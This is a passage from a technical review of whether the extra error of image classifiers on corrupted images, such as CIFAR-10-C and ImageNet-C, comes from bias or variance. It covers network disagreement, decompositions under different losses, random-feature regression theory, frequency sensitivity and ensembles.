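### Disagreement under shift

If the cancellation still held on corrupted images, bias and variance in the class predictions would keep rising by equal amounts. Jiang and colleagues studied a different kind of shift using PACS, a collection of photographs, art, cartoons and sketches of the same seven classes. They trained ResNet-50 networks on one style and tested them on the others. With pretrained networks, error and disagreement roughly matched for most pairs of styles. The exceptions were networks trained on photographs and tested on cartoons or sketches, and those trained on sketches and tested on photographs.

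*Agreement-on-the-Line*, by Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), provides the closest evidence for CIFAR-10-C. They plotted the accuracy of more than 150 trained networks of many designs on corrupted images against their accuracy on clean ones. They then did the same for agreement, the share of images on which two networks predict the same class. Both axes used the probit scale, which converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve (50 percent becomes 0, and 84 percent becomes about 1).

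For fog and snow, the two corruptions in the main results, both plots gave nearly straight lines, and the line for agreement almost coincided with the line for accuracy. The last column shows each line's prediction for a clean value of 95 percent.

| Quantity | Slope | Intercept | $R^2$ | Corrupted value if clean value is 95% (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog, accuracy | 0.834 | −0.228 | 0.995 | 87.4% |
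| Fog, agreement | 0.870 | −0.239 | 0.996 | 88.3% |
| Snow, accuracy | 0.762 | −0.289 | 0.974 | 83.3% |
| Snow, agreement | 0.766 | −0.266 | 0.974 | 84.0% |

If two networks' accuracy equals their agreement on clean images, their accuracy and agreement should therefore be nearly equal under fog or snow. This is the best support for the view that bias and variance rise together, but it does not measure bias and variance separately, because the lines summarise many designs and the pairs often combine two different ones. For these mixed pairs, agreement does not generally equal accuracy even on clean images. All the networks also learned from the same training set, so their disagreement leaves out variance between training samples.

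This evidence need not contradict Yang and colleagues. They decomposed the networks' probabilities, so any loss of certainty under corruption could add to the squared bias they measured, whereas class predictions don't reflect that loss. They also averaged over all the corruptions in CIFAR-10-C. Baek and colleagues found that agreement departs from a linear trend when accuracy does, and accuracy is much more scattered for some of the other corruptions than for fog and snow.

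The match can also fail badly. In D'Amour and colleagues' ObjectNet experiment, the ResNet-50 networks had an error rate of 74.1 percent and a disagreement of 50.9 percent. These give a calculated risk of 1.48, of which 0.97, or about two thirds, is squared bias and 0.51 is variance. The networks differed only in their random seeds, which inflates bias somewhat, but in Jiang and colleagues' experiment sharing the training images produced a difference of only three points between error and disagreement, compared with 23 points here.

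Overconfidence of this kind also limits the use of disagreement to estimate error without labels. *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* (Kirsch and Gal, 2022) reports that an ensemble's calibration can get worse as disagreement rises, which is when an estimate of the error would be most useful. Checking calibration on new data requires labels, which the method was meant to avoid. Baek and colleagues avoid assuming calibration by fitting the line for agreement and using it in place of the line for accuracy. Their method assumes that the two lines coincide, so it cannot test whether they do. Where agreement follows a line, their estimates of the error on shifted data were off by no more than about 2 percentage points on average.

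Work from 2025 and 2026 has not settled how error and disagreement grow together under corruption. *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) cites the results of Jiang and Baek and their colleagues as observations, and notes that neither gives conditions under which separately trained models will agree. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (Marchant, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) studies how much the disagreement between two models changes under shift. Researchers maximise this change to bound the error, but the paper proves that the usual training losses for doing so can miss the true maximum. A maximum found by deliberate search may be far above the disagreement between two ordinary training runs, so it does not estimate variance.

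*Predicting Multi-View Rashomon Representation* (2026) uses ImageNet-C to test a predictor, trained on clean ImageNet, that estimates how strongly different models' internal representations of an image will disagree. The correlation between predicted and measured disagreement fell from 0.726 under the mildest Gaussian noise to 0.394 under the most severe. Heavy noise evidently changes which images the models represent most differently, though two models can represent an image differently and still assign it to the same class.

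## How the choice of measurement moves error between the two terms

Researchers on different sides of this question measured bias in different ways. Yang and colleagues trained the two networks of each pair on different images, D'Amour and colleagues gave all their networks the same images, and Jiang and colleagues compared class predictions instead of probabilities. Some errors count as bias under one of these choices and as variance under another. The split also depends on the number of training images and on how one treats images that no classifier could identify.

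### What stays the same in every training run

Let $Z$ stand for whatever an experimenter holds fixed, such as the training images, and let $\bar f_Z$ be the mean output of all the networks that share it. Repeating the derivation for squared loss with $\bar f_Z$ in place of $\bar f$, and then averaging over the possible values of $Z$, gives

$$B_Z = B + \mathbb{E}_Z\|\bar f_Z - \bar f\|^2, \qquad V_Z = V - \mathbb{E}_Z\|\bar f_Z - \bar f\|^2.$$

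If an experimenter trains every network on the same photographs, the risk stays the same, but part of the variance counts as bias. This is because the experimenter cannot tell the mistakes due to those photographs from the ones that every network would make, whatever its training set. Gupta and colleagues prove the corresponding result for a family of losses that includes cross-entropy.

They also tested this on CIFAR-10 by splitting the dataset into 50 training sets of 1,000 images, and separately into 20 of 2,500, which let them compute the full bias and variance for training sets of each size. Estimates that held the training set fixed overestimated bias and underestimated variance at both sizes. Bootstrap estimates, which imitate new training sets by resampling one set with replacement, were closer but erred in the same direction. Neal and colleagues used bootstrap samples, so their variance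 estimates are probably somewhat too low.

The choice of measurement affects how the corruption gap divides into bias and variance if it moves more error between the two terms on corrupted images than on clean ones. For example, if the predictions of networks trained on different images vary more in fog than in clear weather, training every network on the same images makes bias appear to account for more of the gap than it does.

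Theorists often fix even more by using a fixed-design analysis, which holds the training images constant and redraws only the random errors in the training labels. Yang and colleagues first write that this gives larger bias and smaller variance, which the formula above confirms, but later in their paper they state the opposite. If the initial weights are also fixed and the labels contain no random errors, nothing differs between runs, so the variance is zero on every image and the whole corruption gap is bias by definition.

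Yang and colleagues held none of these sources of randomness fixed in their own experiment. They still found that most of the error was bias, so holding randomness fixed cannot explain their result.

Even Yang and colleagues held the architecture fixed at each point on their curves. Gupta and colleagues varied it on CIFAR-100, comparing ensembles of networks with one depth to ensembles whose members had depths drawn at random from 28, 40 and 52 layers. The mixed ensembles had much lower bias and somewhat higher variance. Some of what Yang and colleagues count as bias may therefore be specific to ResNet34.

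### Variance from images, from weights and from both

Neal and colleagues split the variance into two parts. With $S$ for the training sample and $O$ for the randomness of optimisation, such as the initial weights,

$$V = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S\,\mathrm{Var}_O(f \mid S)}_{\text{due to optimisation}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_S\,\mathbb{E}_O(f \mid S)}_{\text{due to sampling}}.$$

If all the networks share a training set, the variance due to optimisation remains, but the variance due to sampling moves into the bias. To estimate the two, Neal and colleagues trained 100 networks with a single hidden layer at each width, using ten seeds for each of the two averages. On CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of house number photographs, the variance due to optimisation fell with width once the networks were large enough to fit the training data easily. The variance due to sampling rose and then levelled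 off, and it made up most of the total in wide networks. An experiment with a fixed training set would therefore miss most of the variance in wide networks like these.

The labels on the two terms are less informative than they look, because the split between optimisation and sampling depends on whether the formula conditions on the training set or the seed. Suppose there are two training sets, A and B, and two seeds. Trained on A, the model gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 with the first seed and 0.1 with the second. Trained on B, the probabilities are reversed. The mean over seeds is 0.5 for both training sets, so the formula, which conditions on the training set, attributes all the variance to optimisation. But the mean over training sets is also 0.5 for both seeds, so conditioning on the seed instead would attribute all of it to sampling.

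*Understanding Double Descent Requires a Fine-Grained Bias-Variance Decomposition* removes this ambiguity with a third term. With $D$ for the training data and $P$ for the initial parameters,

$$V = V_D + V_P + V_{PD},$$

where $V_D$ is the variance of the mean output for each training set, $V_P$ is the variance of the mean output for each set of initial weights, and $V_{PD}$ is what remains. In the example, $V_D$ and $V_P$ are zero and $V_{PD}$ is the whole variance. Neal and colleagues' "variance due to optimisation" is $V_P + V_{PD}$. Fixing the training data therefore moves only $V_D$ into the bias, while fixing both the data and the weights moves everything.

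Jiang and colleagues' disagreement rates for ResNet-18 networks on clean CIFAR-10 images allow a rough calculation of the three terms. Disagreement fell by about four percentage points when the networks shared their training images, so $V_D$ is about 0.04. It did not fall when they shared only their initial weights, so $V_P$ is about zero, and $V_{PD}$ is the remaining 0.31 or so. Changing either the training images or the initial weights alone changed most of the predictions that could change.

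Training these ResNets on the same images thus left out only about an eighth of the variance, a far smaller share than in Neal and colleagues' wide networks. The two experiments used different architectures, and one measured class predictions while the other measured full outputs. Either difference could explain the gap. Nobody appears to have published how the variance divides in this way on corrupted images, so how much of it D'Amour and colleagues' design leaves out on ImageNet-C is unclear.

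### The choice of loss

Cross-entropy loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. It penalizes confident mistakes far more heavily than squared error does. A network that gives the correct class a probability of 0.001 has a cross-entropy loss of 6.9, while its squared error cannot exceed 2.

It has its own decomposition. Pfau (2025), in *A Generalized Bias-Variance Decomposition for Bregman Divergences*, gives a short proof for the whole family of losses to which it belongs. A Bregman divergence measures how far a convex function lies above its tangent. The squared length of a vector gives squared error, and negative entropy gives the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

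$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_l p_l \log\frac{p_l}{q_l}.$$

For each loss, the proof uses the central prediction with the smallest average divergence to the networks' outputs. With squared error this is the ordinary mean. With cross-entropy it is the geometric mean of the probabilities, rescaled to sum to 1:

$$\bar\pi_l = \frac{\exp(\mathbb{E}_T \log \pi_l)}{\sum_k \exp(\mathbb{E}_T \log \pi_k)},$$

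where $\pi_l$ is one network's probability for class $l$. If $y$ is the correct class, the loss splits into

$$\mathbb{E}_T[-\log \pi_y] = \underbrace{-\log \bar\pi_y}_{\text{bias}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_T\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar\pi\,\|\,\pi)}_{\text{variance}}.$$

Substituting the formula for $\bar\pi$ shows that the variance is minus the logarithm of the denominator. It is zero if all the networks agree, and it becomes very large if every class gets a probability near zero from some of the networks.

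For error rate, Domingos's *A Unified Bias-Variance Decomposition and its Applications* defines bias and variance relative to the networks' most frequent prediction for each image. Bias is 1 if that prediction is wrong and 0 if it is right, and variance is the share of networks that predict something else. Variance adds to the error rate when the most frequent prediction is right, because every network that deviates from it is wrong. When the most frequent prediction is wrong, variance can lower the error rate, because some of the deviating networks may be right. This reduction is smaller with ten classes than with two, because many of the deviating networks pick another wrong class.

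The choice of loss can change whether bias or variance is the larger term. Suppose an image has two possible classes, and every network gives the correct class a probability of 0.999 on the clean version. On the corrupted version, 40 percent of the networks still give it 0.999 and 60 percent give it 0.001. Since the loss on the clean image is almost zero, the table effectively shows the corruption gap.

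| Measure | Total | Bias | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 1.20 | 0.72 | 0.48 |
| Cross-entropy | 4.15 | 1.61 | 2.54 |
| Error rate, Domingos's definitions | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.40, subtracted |
| Error rate, as half the squared error of one-hot predictions | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.24 |

Bias accounts for 60 percent of the gap in squared error, but variance accounts for 61 percent of the gap in cross-entropy. For error rate, whether variance did harm depends on which of the two definitions is used.

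There are many other definitions of bias and variance for error rate. Kohavi and Wolpert (1996), in *Bias Plus Variance Decomposition for Zero-One Loss Functions*, proposed one to avoid the negative variances that earlier definitions allowed. James (2003), in *Variance and Bias for General Loss Functions*, attributes the disagreement to the use of "variance" for both how much predictions vary and how much that variation adds to the error. With squared error these are the same number, but in the example the first is 0.40 and the second is −0.40. On six datasets, James found a median correlation of 81 percent between the two, so how much predictions vary is often a reasonable but not reliable guide to the effect on error.

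In *Bias-variance decompositions*, Heskes (2025) calls a decomposition clean if the variance does not depend on the labels, the bias depends only on the central label and the central prediction, and the terms add up to the expected loss. Heskes proves that, under mild conditions, only Bregman divergences and simple transformations of them have a clean decomposition. Squared error and cross-entropy qualify, but error rate does not. A better definition is therefore unlikely to settle what share of the lost accuracy is due to bias, and the answer will depend on the definition chosen.

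### Why the cross-entropy estimate favours bias

Yang and colleagues also split the cross-entropy loss, but only on ordinary test images. They estimated the centre $\bar\pi$ from the same networks they used to measure the variance around it. The centre of a group of outputs is defined as the point with the smallest average divergence to that group, so the networks' outputs are closer on average to their estimated centre than to the true one. This makes the variance estimate too low. Since they calculated the bias by subtracting the variance from the total loss, the bias estimate is too high by the same amount.

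With squared error, the scatter of two networks around their own mean is on average half the true variance, and the two-network formula corrects for this exactly. Yang and colleagues had no such correction for cross-entropy.

In the example above, two randomly chosen networks agree 52 percent of the time, which gives an estimated variance of 0. When they disagree, the estimate is 2.76. The average estimate is 1.33, about half the true value of 2.54, and subtraction gives a bias of 2.82. An experimenter with only two networks per estimate would conclude that the gap is mostly bias. Doubling the average, which is an exact correction for squared error, gives 2.65 here, which is close to the true value but not exact.

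Yang and colleagues tested how the number of networks affects the estimates by splitting the data into five parts up to four times, which gave between five and 20 networks. As the number grew, the estimated bias fell and the estimated variance rose, but the curves kept their general shape.

Variance may well matter more under cross-entropy. In Yang and colleagues' cross-entropy experiment, the total loss first rose and then fell as the networks got wider. They associate this shape with variance dominating the risk, since bias always fell with width in their experiments. Their estimator, if anything, understates variance. This experiment is hard to compare with their main one because they also trained these networks with cross-entropy, and on only 10,000 images. Gupta and colleagues found more bias than variance under cross-entropy on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but they held the training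 set fixed, which inflates bias. Both results are for clean images.

### Training on half the data

Yang and colleagues trained each network in their main experiment on half of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, so that two networks could have independent training samples. They also trained networks on 10,000 and on 2,500 images, and both bias and variance increased as the training set shrank. Networks trained on the full set should therefore have lower bias and variance on clean images.

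This doesn't determine how the corruption gap would change. More clean photographs constrain a network's output on other clean photographs, but they may barely reduce its errors on foggy ones. The gap could then grow, because the clean risk would fall while the corrupted risk barely changed. If the extra photographs also made the networks agree more on corrupted images, the share due to bias would rise as well.

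There is some evidence that bias becomes relatively more important with more data. When Gupta and colleagues increased the training set from 1,000 images to 2,500, bias exceeded variance by a wider margin. They think bias probably also dominates with the full dataset. But the full dataset has 50,000 images, so this is a long extrapolation, and these experiments also used clean images.

Bootstrap samples only partly avoid shrinking the training set, because a sample of 50,000 drawn with replacement contains about 31,600 different images. A simpler check would be to take the networks that Yang and colleagues trained on 2,500, 10,000 and 25,000 images and test them on CIFAR-10-C. If the share of error due to bias stays level or rises as the training set grows, it probably doesn't fall sharply at 50,000.

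### Error that no classifier could avoid

The squared bias that Yang and colleagues measured includes the error of the best possible classifier. Let $f^*(x)$ be the true frequencies of the classes among all images that look exactly like $x$. The general decomposition that Pfau proves has a separate noise term, and for squared error it gives

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_y\|y - \bar f\|^2}_{\text{measured squared bias}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_y\|y - f^*\|^2}_{\text{irreducible error}} + \underbrace{\|f^* - \bar f\|^2}_{\text{avoidable bias}}.$$

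Suppose a corruption turns equal numbers of cat and dog photographs into the same grey blur. The best possible prediction is a probability of 0.5 for each animal, which has a squared error of 0.50. If every network predicts this, the measured squared bias is 0.50 and the variance is zero, even though no network could have done better.

Researchers commonly ignore the irreducible error. Domingos sets it to zero because it is very difficult to estimate, and argues that this does little harm to comparisons of bias and variance between learning algorithms. That is reasonable as long as the test images stay the same, because the irreducible error then cancels out. It does not cancel in the corruption gap, because corruption can destroy the information that identifies the object.

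If a person or a machine can identify an object from the corrupted image alone, the image must still contain enough information to identify it. The unavoidable part of the error is the error rate of the best possible classifier, so it can be no larger than the lowest error rate anyone has achieved.

Human accuracy also gives such a bound, but often a loose one. In Li and colleagues' LAION-C study, the best model was more accurate than the best human observer, so human error on corrupted images can overstate the unavoidable error. A model's error before it has learned a distortion can overstate it too, since fine-tuning removed most of one model's errors on images redrawn as vertical lines.

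The best entries on the RobustBench leaderboard misclassify about 7.2 percent of the images in CIFAR-10-C, so the unavoidable error rate is at most about 7.2 percent. The standard network on the leaderboard misclassifies 26.5 percent, so at least 19 of those 26.5 points are avoidable. One-hot predictions with an error rate of 7.2 percent have a squared-error risk of 0.144, so the irreducible squared error is at most about 0.14.

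This is an average over all severities. If all the remaining errors were at severity 5, they would make up 36 percent of the images at that severity. The bound is therefore much weaker for severe corruptions, where unavoidable error is also most likely.

### Which choices could reverse the bias result

Irreducible error alone probably could not reverse Yang and colleagues' result. Squared bias rose by roughly 0.25 in the widest networks. Even if irreducible error accounts for 0.14 of that rise, avoidable bias still rose by about 0.11. Variance seems to have roughly doubled from a clean value of at most 0.09, so it rose by about 0.09 or less. These figures are close enough that the result could well reverse at severity 5, but on average the true irreducible error is probably well below its upper bound.

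The size of the training set could change the proportions of bias and variance, but they would reverse only if the second 25,000 clean photographs removed more than half of the extra bias on corrupted images. That seems unlikely for networks still trained without noise or fog. Holding more of the training randomness fixed could only increase the measured bias.

The choice of loss is the one most likely to reverse the result. Cross-entropy gives great weight to images on which some networks are confidently wrong and others are not, while squared error limits the influence of these images. Researchers could test this with existing methods by splitting cross-entropy into bias and variance on CIFAR-10-C, using enough networks that adding more no longer raises the estimated variance.

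## Which term grows in linear models that can be solved exactly

In theory, either bias or variance can grow on corrupted images. In a linear model, noise in the image raises squared bias if models from different training runs respond to it in the same way, and raises variance if they respond differently. This follows from simple algebra, and either term can also grow in more complex solvable models.

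### Noise in the input of a linear model

Suppose a linear model's output is $w\cdot x$, where $x$ is an image and $w$ is a vector of learned weights. The weights depend on the training randomness, and $\bar w = \mathbb{E}_T\,w$ is their mean. The label $y$ is a number that depends only on the clean image. The corruption replaces $x$ with $x+e$, where the noise $e$ has mean zero and variance $s^2$ in each coordinate and is independent of everything else.

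The averaged predictor returns $\bar w\cdot(x+e)$, so its error is $(y-\bar w\cdot x)-\bar w\cdot e$. When one squares this and averages over the noise, the cross term vanishes because $e$ has mean zero, and $(\bar w\cdot e)^2$ averages to $s^2\|\bar w\|^2$. A single model deviates from the averaged predictor by $(w-\bar w)\cdot(x+e)$. The same steps show that the noise adds $s^2$ times the expected squared length of $w-\bar w$, which is the sum of the variances of the individual weights, or the trace of their covariance matrix. Hence

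$$\Delta B = s^2\,\|\bar w\|^2, \qquad \Delta V = s^2\,\mathrm{tr}\,\mathrm{Cov}(w).$$

If $\|\bar w\|^2 = 1$ and $s^2 = 0.5$, squared bias rises by 0.50 whether the trace is 0.1 or 2. Variance rises by 0.05 when the trace is 0.1 and by 1.00 when it is 2.

A trace of 2 may not affect predictions on clean images. Suppose 400 coordinates are zero in every clean image. Gradient descent changes a weight in proportion to its input, so these 400 weights keep their random starting values. If each starting value has mean zero and variance 0.005, they contribute 2 to the trace. These weights have no effect on clean images, so the models' predictions can be identical there but differ widely under noise. Starting the weights at zero would remove this variance, and weight decay during training would reduce it.

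This is the linear version of the variance view, similar to the effect in Ramé and colleagues' kernel formula. The bias view corresponds to the opposite case, in which a fine pattern in the training images helps predict the label. Every run then puts weight on the pattern with the same sign, so noise that disturbs it causes similar errors in all the models.

Squared bias and variance can also move in opposite directions. Halving the contrast cuts variance to a quarter, as in the earlier kernel example, but it halves the averaged predictor's output. If that output equaled the target $y$ on the clean image, squared bias rises from 0 to $y^2/4$.

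### Random features and shifted inputs

The noisy-input calculation takes $\bar w$ and $\mathrm{Cov}(w)$ as given. In *Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression*, Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington (2021) derived bias and variance from the training procedure, for a model somewhat closer to a neural network. Its first layer has fixed, random weights. An activation function, such as one that sets negative values to zero, turns that layer's outputs into "random features". Training fits only the output weights, using ridge regression, which minimises squared error plus a penalty on large weights.

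The inputs are Gaussian, with covariance matrix $\Sigma$ in training and $\Sigma^*$ at test time. The same linear rule generates the training and test labels, with random noise added only to the training labels. Bias and variance are defined by averaging over the training sample, the first-layer weights and the label noise, so differences between runs count as variance. The formulas are exact in the limit where the numbers of training examples, input coordinates and features all grow in fixed proportion.

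To describe the shift, take the principal directions of the training inputs. These are perpendicular directions $v_i$ along which the inputs vary independently, with variances $\lambda_i$. The overlap coefficient

$$r_i = v_i^\top\,\Sigma^*\,v_i$$

is the variance of the test inputs along the same direction. Without a shift, $r_i=\lambda_i$. Tripuraneni and colleagues call one shift harder than another if its total test variance is at least as large and the ratio of its overlap coefficients to the other's never rises as $\lambda_i$ increases. Compared with no shift, a hard shift thus moves test variance towards directions in which the training inputs varied little. Many pairs of shifts cannot be ranked at all, because one is worse in some directions and better in others.

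### The effect of a harder shift on each term

When the training and test inputs have the same total variance, a harder shift never lowers squared bias. The formula makes the reason clear. For a number $\kappa$ that depends on the training set-up but not on the test inputs,

$$B = \text{average over } i \text{ of } \frac{r_i}{(1+\kappa\lambda_i)^2}.$$

The averaged model fails to learn a fraction $1/(1+\kappa\lambda_i)$ of the true weight in direction $i$. This fraction is largest in directions where $\lambda_i$ is small, and under a hard shift the test variance lies in those directions.

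The total error does not fall either, provided the label noise is small enough. With inputs of average variance 1 and the activation function that sets negative values to zero, this means a label noise variance of at most about 0.36. However, Tripuraneni and colleagues give an example in which the variance term falls as the shift gets harder, and with large label noise it falls so much that the total error falls too.

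A small example, calculated from their formulas, shows how much the result depends on the amount of training data. The training inputs have variance 2 in a third of the directions and 0.5 in the rest. The test inputs have variance 1 in every direction, so the total variance is unchanged and the shift is hard. The label noise has variance 0.56 throughout. The first row is linear regression without a penalty. The other two rows use unlimited random features and the best possible penalty, so they are equivalent to ordinary ridge regression.

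| Training examples per input coordinate | Squared bias, no shift | Squared bias, shifted | Variance, no shift | Variance, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, no penalty | 0 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| 1, ridge | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 0.25, ridge | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.16 | 0.12 |

The same shift increases only variance in the first row and only bias in the second. In the third, it raises bias and lowers variance. Unpenalised regression with plenty of data gets the weights right on average, so its errors come only from label noise, which differs between training sets. With little data and a penalty, every run keeps the weights close to zero in the directions that varied least in the training data, so those weights differ little between runs. On average, they reach only about 8 percent of their true values.

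### Width and the gap

Adding random features never increases squared bias when the training and test inputs have the same total variance. Bias can increase if the totals differ. In one of Tripuraneni and colleagues' examples, the test inputs have a quarter of the variance of the training inputs, and bias eventually rises as features are added. The variance term peaks when the number of features equals the number of training examples, then falls as more features are added. Their proof that it falls assumes a ridge penalty of zero, but numerical results suggest that it also falls with a penalty.

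Let $R$ be the number of features per training example. Without a penalty and with $R>1$, the errors take the form

$$E_{\text{clean}} = a + \frac{A}{R-1}, \qquad E_{\text{shifted}} = a' + \frac{A'}{R-1},$$

where the four constants do not depend on the width. For a hard shift at equal scale, $A'$ is at least as large as $A$, so the gap between the two errors shrinks or stays the same as the model gets wider. Eliminating $R$ shows that the shifted error is a linear function of the clean error, with slope $A'/A$. A given improvement on clean inputs therefore brings an equal or larger improvement on shifted ones. The exact line requires a penalty of zero. A small penalty bends it slightly, and with fewer features than examples the relation is clearly curved.

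Only the variance term depends on width in these formulas. A proof in the supplement to *Overparameterization Improves Robustness to Covariate Shift in High Dimensions*, a shorter paper by the same three researchers, shows that squared bias does not change with width in this regime. Yang and colleagues, however, saw bias fall steadily as their ResNets got wider. Random-feature models and ResNets can therefore become more robust with size for different reasons, so correctly predicting the total error would not confirm the theory's account of bias and variance.

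Tripuraneni and colleagues compare their line with published ImageNet accuracies. The slope across many models was 1.37 on a set of altered images they call greyscale corruptions and 0.95 on an easier set whose labels human annotators agreed on. As predicted, the first slope is above 1 and the second is below 1, but the data are error rates of individual models and include no estimates of bias or variance.

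Their two papers contain no experiment on CIFAR-10-C, but *Minimum-Norm Interpolation Under Covariate Shift* (2024) does. It studies linear models that fit the training data exactly with the smallest possible weights, and tests whether extra parameters help such models when they are trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on CIFAR-10-C. It also tests ResNet-18 networks on the benchmark's blur and noise. A benefit from extra parameters could come from lower bias, lower variance or both, so it would not show which term is responsible for the gap.

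### Labels of corrupted inputs

The result about bias does not apply to corrupted images, because Tripuraneni and colleagues' model computes labels from the shifted input. If noise turns $x$ into $x+e$, their model labels the new input $\beta\cdot(x+e)$, where $\beta$ is the vector of weights in the true linear rule. But a noisy photograph of a dog keeps the label of the clean photograph, which corresponds to $\beta\cdot x$.

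In their ordering, adding equal noise to every coordinate is a hard shift, since it raises variance by the largest proportion in the directions that varied least. The two labelling rules then give

$$\Delta B = s^2\|\beta-\bar w\|^2 \;\text{ if the label follows the noise}, \qquad \Delta B = s^2\|\bar w\|^2 \;\text{ if it does not}.$$

With $\|\beta\|^2=1$ and $s^2=0.5$ as before, a model that learns the true weights exactly has no extra bias under the first rule and 0.50 under the second. A model with all weights at zero has 0.50 under the first and none under the second. Noise raises bias under the first rule because the models have learned too little about some directions, and under the second because they respond to those directions at all. The theorem that harder shifts raise bias therefore does not support Yang and colleagues' result, although the effect has the same sign in both.

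The variance formula survives the change, because variance does not involve the test labels. For additive noise it is $s^2\,\mathrm{tr}\,\mathrm{Cov}(w)$ under either rule.

Noise in this linear setting also destroys information, so some of the extra bias is unavoidable. If the clean inputs are Gaussian with variance 1 in each coordinate, the best prediction from the noisy input is $\tfrac23\,\beta\cdot(x+e)$, which has a squared error of 0.33. Even a predictor designed for this noise would therefore have two thirds of the 0.50 increase in measured bias. Photographs are much more redundant than independent Gaussian coordinates, and the best networks' results on CIFAR-10-C suggest that a much smaller share of the error on that dataset is unavoidable.

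### Frequencies to which networks are sensitive

Whether real networks resemble the case with a small trace or the one with a large trace is an empirical matter. Fourier analysis offers a way to study it, by describing an image as a sum of waves. Low-frequency waves make up broad changes in brightness or colour, and high-frequency waves make up fine detail. If the noise has power $N_k$ at frequency $k$, is independent between frequencies, and meets a weight $w_k$ there, the linear formulas become

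$$\Delta B = \sum_k N_k\,|\bar w_k|^2, \qquad \Delta V = \sum_k N_k\,\mathrm{Var}(w_k).$$

A corruption thus does harm only at frequencies where it has power and the models have weight.

*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) measured the power of the corruptions in CIFAR-10-C at different frequencies. Natural images have most of their power at low frequencies. Gaussian noise spreads its power evenly, so it is relatively strong at high frequencies. Many kinds of blur mainly remove or alter fine detail, while fog and contrast changes act mostly at low frequencies.

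They then measured sensitivity by adding a single wave of fixed size to the test images and recording the error rate at each frequency. A WideResNet trained normally on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet were both highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. Some waves pushed ImageNet accuracy below 10 percent. People could still recognise the objects in these images, so the errors are avoidable.

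The same WideResNet's accuracy on CIFAR-10-C roughly fits this pattern. Accuracy was 96.3 percent on clean images, 94.9 percent under brightness changes and 90.0 percent in fog, but 67.7 percent under shot noise and 54.3 percent under impulse noise. The fit is loose, since contrast changes lowered accuracy slightly more than defocus blur did, and the corruptions also differ in overall strength.

Networks may share this sensitivity because fine detail carries a lot of information about the class. Yin and colleagues trained and tested ImageNet networks on images with the low frequencies removed, and the networks reached more than 50 percent accuracy from detail that is almost invisible to people. Training should therefore lead most networks to use this detail, whatever their seed or sample. In the linear model, this would make $\bar w_k$ large at high frequencies and so raise bias under noise.

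Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023) later tested networks using the input gradient, which describes how the output responds to a tiny change in each pixel. In *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, they found that networks are consistently sensitive to particular frequencies, which depend on the dataset, training method and architecture. Yang and colleagues held all three fixed at each width, so their networks probably shared the frequencies that affected them most.

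Models can be sensitive to the same frequencies without producing bias. Suppose half the models have weight $+1$ at some frequency and the other half have $-1$. All are equally sensitive to it, but the mean weight $\bar w_k$ is zero, so noise at that frequency adds only variance. Yin and colleagues added each wave with a random sign and recorded only errors, so their sensitivity maps cannot distinguish this case from one in which every model has weight $+1$. They also compared networks trained by different methods rather than repeated runs of one method.

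A direct test would apply the two-network estimate to input gradients, which for a linear model are the weights. The test would compute the gradients $g_1$ and $g_2$ of the same output for the same image in two independently trained networks. Their inner product $g_1\cdot g_2$ estimates the squared length of the mean gradient, and $\tfrac12\|g_1-g_2\|^2$ estimates the trace of the covariance. For weak noise, the ratio of these estimates would predict how the added sensitivity divides between bias and variance.

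### Limits of the linear account

Under stronger corruptions, a network's gradient no longer describes its response well. Noise with mean zero never changes the average output of a linear model, but it can change a network's because the activation function treats positive and negative values differently. If a unit's input is zero on the clean image and the corruption adds such noise, Gaussian with standard deviation $s$, an activation function that sets negative values to zero gives an average output of about $0.4s$. These shifts could push the networks towards different wrong classes, or push them all towards the same one, which would add bias that the linear formulas leave out.

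Fog is an example of a corruption that frequency power doesn't fully describe. Yin and colleagues added artificial noise to the training images, with the same typical power as fog at every frequency. Accuracy under the most severe fog fell from 74.3 to 46.3 percent. Real fog has spatial structure that this noise lacks, and the network's response evidently depended on that structure.

In the limit that makes it solvable, the random-feature model can learn only linear functions of the input, and its first layer stays random instead of adapting to the data. Tripuraneni and colleagues leave models that learn their features to future work. Their results show that, even without deep learning, wider models can have lower error under shift, and shifted error can be a linear function of clean error. How a trained ResNet's extra error divides between bias and variance depends on its learned features,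 which this theory does not model.

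## What averaging, augmentation and adaptation remove

Averaging enough networks should remove most of the extra error on corrupted images if that error is mostly variance. If it is mostly bias, a remedy has to change what the networks learn or how they process corrupted images. Results on CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C are more consistent with mostly bias. But most researchers recorded only accuracy or total error, so we often have to infer whether a remedy reduced bias or variance.

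### Ensembles of ten networks

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) tested ensembles on 16 kinds of corruption at five severities. Each ensemble averaged the predicted probabilities of ten ResNets, with 20 layers for CIFAR-10 and 50 for ImageNet. All ten networks trained on the full training set but started from different random weights.

Accuracy and calibration got worse as severity increased. Ensembles were the most accurate of the methods compared under shift, and they were also better calibrated than the others at high severities. Ovadia and colleagues show the results for each severity only as box plots. Their tables pool the severities and give quartiles of the Brier score, which is the same squared distance as the risk. (Their formula divides it by the number of classes, but the values in the tables are too large for that.)

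| Dataset | Quartile of corrupted test sets | One network | Ensemble of ten | Reduction (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Lower | 0.243 | 0.165 | 32% |
| CIFAR-10 | Median | 0.425 | 0.299 | 30% |
| CIFAR-10 | Upper | 0.747 | 0.572 | 23% |
| ImageNet | Lower | 0.553 | 0.503 | 9% |
| ImageNet | Median | 0.733 | 0.667 | 9% |
| ImageNet | Upper | 0.914 | 0.835 | 9% |

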